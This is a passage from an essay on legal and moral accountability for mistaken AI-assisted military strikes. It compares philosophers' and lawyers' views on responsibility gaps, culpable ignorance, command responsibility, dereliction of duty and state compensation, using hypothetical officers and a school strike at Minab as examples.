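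This reply is less convincing when the commander had good reason to trust the system. A program might pass every sensible test and then fail in a way nobody could have foreseen. West accepts that no individual would be criminally liable for such an error, and says the state should be held responsible instead.

Sparrow's argument therefore depends on whether someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. Everyday cases suggest that this isn't so. A careful driver may kill a child who runs into the road. The driver then has to explain what happened, and an insurer may have to pay, but nobody has to be guilty. The comparison only partly supports West, because an army that adopts a targeting system also decides how many such accidents it will tolerate.

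### Ignorance that excuses and ignorance that doesn't

Alexander Guerrero (2007) offers a stricter principle in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*. Under this principle, people who know that they don't know whether a living thing has significant moral status are blameworthy for killing it unless they believe something of substantial moral importance compels them to. Guerrero was writing about cases such as killing animals, where the doubt is about how much a creature matters. In targeting, everyone agrees that the person matters, and the doubt is about whether that person is a lawful target.

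The principle can be extended to that doubt. An officer who isn't sure that a man is a fighter would then need a strong reason to kill him now. A rocket about to launch could be such a reason, but a place on a list that planners drew up weeks ago could not. Armies nearly always believe that their reasons are strong, so the principle's effect depends heavily on who judges those reasons. The principle also covers only people who recognise their doubt. An officer who feels certain because the screen shows "verified" doesn't know there is a reason to be cautious.

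Holly Smith's 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance* describes a doctor who harms a premature baby with too much oxygen after failing to read the research showing the danger. The doctor means well and doesn't know the treatment is harmful, but is arguably to blame for not knowing. An officer is in a similar position if they dismiss a warning that their data is old and then sincerely believe the data.

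Tracing blame to earlier choices can go too far. A finance official who cut a translator's post five years before a strike contributed to the targeting staff's ignorance, but could hardly have foreseen that strike. The case for blame is much stronger when someone ignored a specific warning shortly before an attack.

Developers can also benefit from ignorance. Logan, drawing on work by Peters, warned that calling AI impossible to understand gives its developers an excuse. The excuse is tempting because opacity sounds like something nobody could have changed. If a developer instead states that a model mislabels one truck in twenty by day and that nobody has tested it at night, the buyer has to decide whether to use it at night. If the buyer uses it at night and a strike goes wrong, an inquiry can establish who took the risk. A general notice that "outputs may contain errors" protects the developer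 without giving the buyer anything to act on.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler worries more about leaders than developers. Confidence scores and approval procedures can act as "moral insulation", letting a leader feel that the system has authorised a killing and that no one has personally chosen it. Even good procedures can do this, because corroboration, challenge and authentication all produce paperwork that someone can use to avoid responsibility. Filler also distinguishes traceability from accountability, because a log may show who approved a strike, but accountability requires that person to answer for it.

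In Filler's view, even a justified killing leaves a moral burden that the commander should feel. Refusing to use AI doesn't remove that burden, because a commander who rejects a more precise tool to keep a clear conscience may accept avoidable deaths. But outsiders can't inspect a commander's conscience, and a commander who feels terrible guilt might still have checked nothing.

### Three officers and the same mistake

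Suppose three officers in different towns each have an hour to decide whether to strike a building that software has identified as a command post. Each officer believes an attack is being organised from the building and approves the strike. Each building actually houses a clinic, and each strike kills 12 people. The clinics moved in overnight, after the last satellite pass, and no available source had reported the move.

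Reyes studies the latest image, has a linguist read the original intercepts and asks another analyst to argue against the strike. All the evidence still points to a command post. Holt accepts the software's label within seconds. Marsh does none of Reyes's checks but signs, without reading, a form stating that all of them have been done.

| View | Reyes, who made every useful check | Holt, who made none | Marsh, who signed without reading |
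|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Perhaps nobody is to blame | No gap, because Holt could have checked | No gap, because Marsh could have checked |
| Whoever deploys a system answers for it | Must explain, but acted with care | Must explain, and acted without care | Must explain, and acted without care |
| Don't know, don't kill | Blameless if the danger was pressing enough | To blame, if aware of the doubt | Unclear, since Marsh may have felt no doubt |
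| Culpable ignorance | Excused | To blame for not knowing | To blame for not knowing |
| Moral ownership | Still carries the deaths | Gave up judgement to a machine | Gave up judgement and used a form as cover |

Holt has a serious defence. Holt would not have saved anyone by making all of Reyes's checks, because no available source showed the clinic. It's therefore doubtful that Holt's carelessness caused these 12 deaths, even if Holt deserves blame for taking the risk.

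If the clinics had been there for six years, Reyes would have found one and called off the strike, while Holt and Marsh would have attacked. Suppose that, out of 1,000 proposed targets, 30 are long-established clinics and two are clinics that moved in overnight. Officers who acted like Reyes would hit only the two new clinics, while officers who acted like Holt would hit all 32. This is a good reason to punish Holt's conduct even after a strike in which it did not change the outcome.

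Marsh arguably behaved worse than Holt, because the false form could mislead a commander before the strike and an inquiry after it. Making a false official statement is itself an offence under American military law. But if headquarters gave Marsh's unit five minutes for a form that takes thirty, most of the blame may belong higher up.

These officers are responsible because each had the authority to refuse and a real opportunity to check. Their responsibility can't come from following good practice, or Holt could escape it by checking nothing. If Holt had had no images, no linguist and only a few seconds, Holt's authority would have been little more than formal, and much of the responsibility would have passed to whoever set up the desk that way. Officers who use the opportunity to check are still responsible, but checking limits how much they can be blamed.

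### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

International criminal law would treat the three officers much more alike. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge. Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. The most relevant crimes are intentional attacks on civilians and on civilian objects. None of the three knew that the building was a clinic, so any conviction would be very unlikely.

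The person who set the error rate for a large campaign would have known that some strikes would almost certainly be mistakes. If a force strikes 1,000 targets that are each 98 per cent certain, and the errors are independent, the chance of making no mistakes is about one in 600 million. A prosecutor could say that the commander who chose this standard knew the strikes would kill civilians. The defence would reply that the commander directed every attack at a suspected fighter, and that every army at war knows it will make some mistakes. Courts would probably accept that reply, because otherwise almost any large bombing campaign would be a crime.

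Recklessness would fit this commander better. It means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, whereas a negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have seen. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges held that wilfully attacking civilians could include attacking them recklessly, but not negligently. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, reads Article 30 as excluding recklessness and says the International Criminal Court confirmed this in its case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga.

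Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, draw a more hopeful lesson from the same case. In 2014 the court convicted Katanga as an accessory to crimes in the village of Bogoro because he had helped to arm and organise the attackers. Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators" and to convict people who knowingly contribute to a system likely to cause unlawful deaths. Those people could include programmers and procurement officers as well as operators.

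The two readings of the case are partly compatible. The judges were flexible about how someone could contribute to a crime, but stricter about what that person had to know. Katanga helped a group that he knew intended to attack civilians. A targeting staff trying to hit fighters has no such purpose, and software has no purpose that a court could call criminal. The Katanga judgment is therefore little help in assigning responsibility for honest mistakes, though it could help if the staff knew that its commanders wanted to hit civilians.

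### What commanders must answer for

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. It developed largely from the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had committed atrocities. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies it to military commanders who knew or should have known of the crimes, but to civilian superiors only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

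"Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, which explains its appeal in AI cases. Scharf and Bazzy propose treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders have a duty to train their subordinates, intervene to prevent violations, and discipline offenders. For software, training would mean proper design and testing, and intervention would mean monitoring the system and stopping it if necessary. Any discipline would fall on the people at fault.

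These are sensible duties, but the doctrine normally requires that a subordinate has committed a crime. If Holt reports to a colonel and Holt's mistake wasn't a crime, the colonel isn't criminally responsible under Article 28, however badly the colonel ran the unit. Calling the software a subordinate doesn't fix this, since software can't form criminal intent. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers as commanders in some cases, although a developer usually can't call off a strike.

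They reject strict liability, which would allow people to be convicted without proof of fault. Adopting strict liability would require a new treaty and changes to the Rome Statute, and they fear that reopening existing treaties could weaken them. They think judges can adapt current doctrines instead. A defence lawyer would answer that the Rome Statute bars judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy, and that treating an AI system as a "digital subordinate" seems to do this.

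### Discipline

American military law offers an easier route through Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which punishes dereliction of duty. According to Just Security, prosecutors must show that service members had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They don't have to prove that anyone intended to hit civilians. Holt and Marsh could face this charge, but Reyes could not.

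The penalties for negligent dereliction of duty are light compared with those for war crimes. In the 2019 edition of the American Manual for Courts-Martial, the maximum when the dereliction caused a death was 18 months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge. The law also covers only service members, which leaves out most civilian intelligence analysts, contractors and political leaders.

Armed forces often impose only administrative penalties. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the American military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had wrongly located a Yugoslav arms agency there. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Such penalties can end careers and probably make colleagues more careful, but victims' relatives may see little connection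 between a reprimand and the deaths.

### States and compensation

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under rules that the United Nations' International Law Commission published in 2001, anything a state's armed forces do in an official role counts as an act of the state, even if they exceed their orders. If the act breaches international law, the state must stop it and repair the harm. West argues that governments wanting the benefits of autonomous weapons must also accept responsibility for the weapons' unpredictable errors.

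Enforcement is the main problem. The International Court of Justice could hear *Oil Platforms* because a 1955 treaty between Iran and the United States gave it jurisdiction, but the American government announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2018. A claim also requires a breach. Under the American reading of the law, a strike like Reyes's would be lawful because the belief behind it was honest and reasonable. The families of those 12 people would then have no claim, although their loss would be the same as that of the families of Holt's victims.

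*War Torts* (Rebecca Crootof, 2022) proposes an international system in which states would pay for civilian harm in war, whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. A tort is a civil wrong for which someone owes compensation, such as injuring a person through careless driving. The system would exist alongside criminal law, much as a careless driver can face both a prosecution and a lawsuit.

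Governments have sometimes paid without admitting that they broke the law. The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of those killed in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. The families received $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. These payments required long negotiations between governments, and most families who lose someone in an air strike have no government able to negotiate for them.

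Compulsory payments could also make checking targets financially worthwhile. If analysts spent 15 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, at $100 an hour, the checks would cost $25,000. At $300,000 per death, a single mistake that killed 100 people would cost $30 million, so the checks would save money on average if they had more than a 1 in 1,200 chance of preventing it.

The great advantage of compensation is that families wouldn't have to prove what an officer was thinking. But rich states could treat the payments as a minor expense, and taxpayers would pay rather than the officers who made the mistake. Someone would also have to decide which army caused which deaths, and Kareem's lawsuit over attacks in Syria failed on that question. Compensation would therefore work better as an addition to discipline than as a replacement for it.

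### Were mistakes ever punished?

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller questions whether AI creates a new problem. Soldiers commit no war crime if they honestly mistake a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank and attack it, or if a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller therefore thinks that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the existing one. If the weapons misidentify fewer targets than people do, the gap may be smaller.

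In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo accepts that the accountability gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. Bo also objects to comparing humans with machines when most strikes involve both. People choose the training data, and the software then shapes what other people see, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether a person or the software caused an error. Few statistics exist on how often human targeting goes wrong, so Heller's comparison also lacks a reliable baseline.

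Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how people in a targeting process come to feel blameless. The officer who estimated the casualties may feel that the commander demanded an unrealistic figure. The commander may think that the estimate was sound and the risk acceptable, and both can blame the intelligence. When the process also uses software, everyone involved can blame that too.

Heller's comparison should also include the number of strikes. If an army makes 100 strikes with a 4 per cent error rate, it makes four mistakes. If software halves the error rate but allows 1,000 strikes, the army makes 20 mistakes, so five times as many may go unpunished even though each strike is less likely to be a mistake.

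Heller is right that it would be odd to demand a culprit for every machine error while excusing the same error by a pilot. Bo would demand more accountability in both cases. She expects future prosecutions to focus less on who intended an attack and more on who failed to supervise a system or ignored a foreseeable risk. She doesn't explain in detail how courts could do this under the present text of Article 30, so her argument is better evidence of where the law should go than of what it now allows.

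### Applying the law to Minab

The International Criminal Court is unlikely to try anyone for Minab. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute. Iran could still accept the court's jurisdiction for this case. The Security Council could also refer the case to the court, but the United States could veto the referral. Even with jurisdiction, prosecutors would have to prove intent. Just Security concludes that a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of intent if nobody involved knew that the building was a school. The prosecutors' case would be stronger if an officer learned what had happened and could have stopped a later missile, but there is no public evidence of that.

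The UN mission's finding of recklessness would matter more to a court that followed the Galić judgment. An American court would instead apply the federal war crimes statute, which covers murder and intentionally causing serious injury but excludes collateral damage and deaths from a lawful attack. The statute also lets the Secretary of Defense advise on whether to prosecute.

Just Security considered command responsibility unlikely without evidence that commanders had received a specific warning about the site. It wrote this before the July reports that senior commanders had bypassed alerts about old data. Those reports weaken this part of its analysis but don't overturn it, because an alert that a record is old gives a commander a reason to check it without revealing that the building is a school. Just Security also used the "consciously disregarded" test, which the Rome Statute applies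 to civilian superiors. For military commanders, the test would be whether they should have known, which is easier to prove. Prosecutors would still need to identify a subordinate's crime.

Dereliction of duty therefore remains the most realistic charge, and the alerts make it much more plausible because they could help prove that a commander knew the data needed checking and chose not to check it. A commander might reply that the same alert appeared on nearly every target. That would be a weak excuse for ignoring the alerts, but it might persuade a court that the warning system was badly designed. If the commander replied that a superior had approved the shortcut, the investigation would move up the chain of command.

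Different people had different opportunities to prevent the strike. The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 recorded it and seems to have done more than anyone else. The officials who later reviewed the entry without correcting it could face discipline, though many may be civilians outside military law. The officer who approved the target might resemble any of the three officers in the example, depending on whether they received the alert and what checks they made.

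President Trump reportedly pressed for the early attack, and Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the civilian-protection staff. Both men influenced the conditions in which everyone else worked, but a court-martial can't try either of them. In 2024 the Supreme Court also gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. That leaves Congress and the voters to judge these decisions, and both need facts that the Pentagon has not released.

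The case against the United States as a state is easier to make. Its forces fired the missile, and there is strong evidence that they failed to take feasible precautions. If they did fail, the United States would owe reparations, even though Iran has no obvious court where it could claim them. Under Crootof's system, the United States would owe compensation as soon as someone established that the missile was American, which investigators had largely done within two weeks.

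### Blame for the nearest person

When the law offers no easy way to hold senior people responsible, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator instead protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. Bo recounts that airline pilots were still the main people blamed for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

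In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the software didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided the company wasn't criminally liable. The safety driver, who according to the police had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, but so were the people who relied on one bored person to catch the system's mistakes.

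Devitt calls military operators in this position "cooked apples", meaning good soldiers whose institutions put them in situations where they can hardly act well, unlike bad apples, who kill civilians deliberately. Devitt draws on Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from "systemic" civilian deaths that result from an army's rules, procedures and training. Crawford argues that armies often describe systemic deaths as accidents or blame them on a few soldiers. Filler similarly warns that senior leaders may plead ignorance while their subordinates take the blame.

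To guard against this, aviation safety experts use a substitution test, which asks whether other people with the same training would probably have made the same mistake in the same position. If nine out of ten officers would have approved a target, replacing the one who did will prevent very little. But the test shouldn't excuse everyone. If every officer in Marsh's unit signs forms without reading them, the test reveals a problem with the commander but doesn't make the false statements acceptable.

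People can also blame the machine. The September headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) mentions only AI, although the officials cited had named several causes. Blaming AI lets people off more easily than blaming an operator does, because it overlooks people's decision to rely too heavily on the system.

Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, suggests looking at the whole organisation. Its "accountability surface" is the extent to which it actually holds people accountable for harm. The term resembles "attack surface", which in computer security means the extent to which a system is open to hacking, but a larger accountability surface is better. Under this approach, a new tool is judged by whether it would enlarge or shrink that surface, even if it also makes harm less likely.

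Involving more people doesn't necessarily enlarge the accountability surface, since it can make it harder to find out who was responsible. Holland Michel recommends listing the ways a system and its users could fail and asking who would answer for each. A single button that dismisses 500 alerts about old data for a whole team would shrink the surface, while making a named officer answer for each dismissal would enlarge it.

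To measure accountability, an army could count how many of its mistaken strikes led to consequences for anyone. The Kabul strike led to none, and the Pentagon has announced no discipline over Minab. An army could improve its figures by punishing junior operators, so the count would also have to include the rank of each person punished and whether they had enough time, information and authority to refuse.
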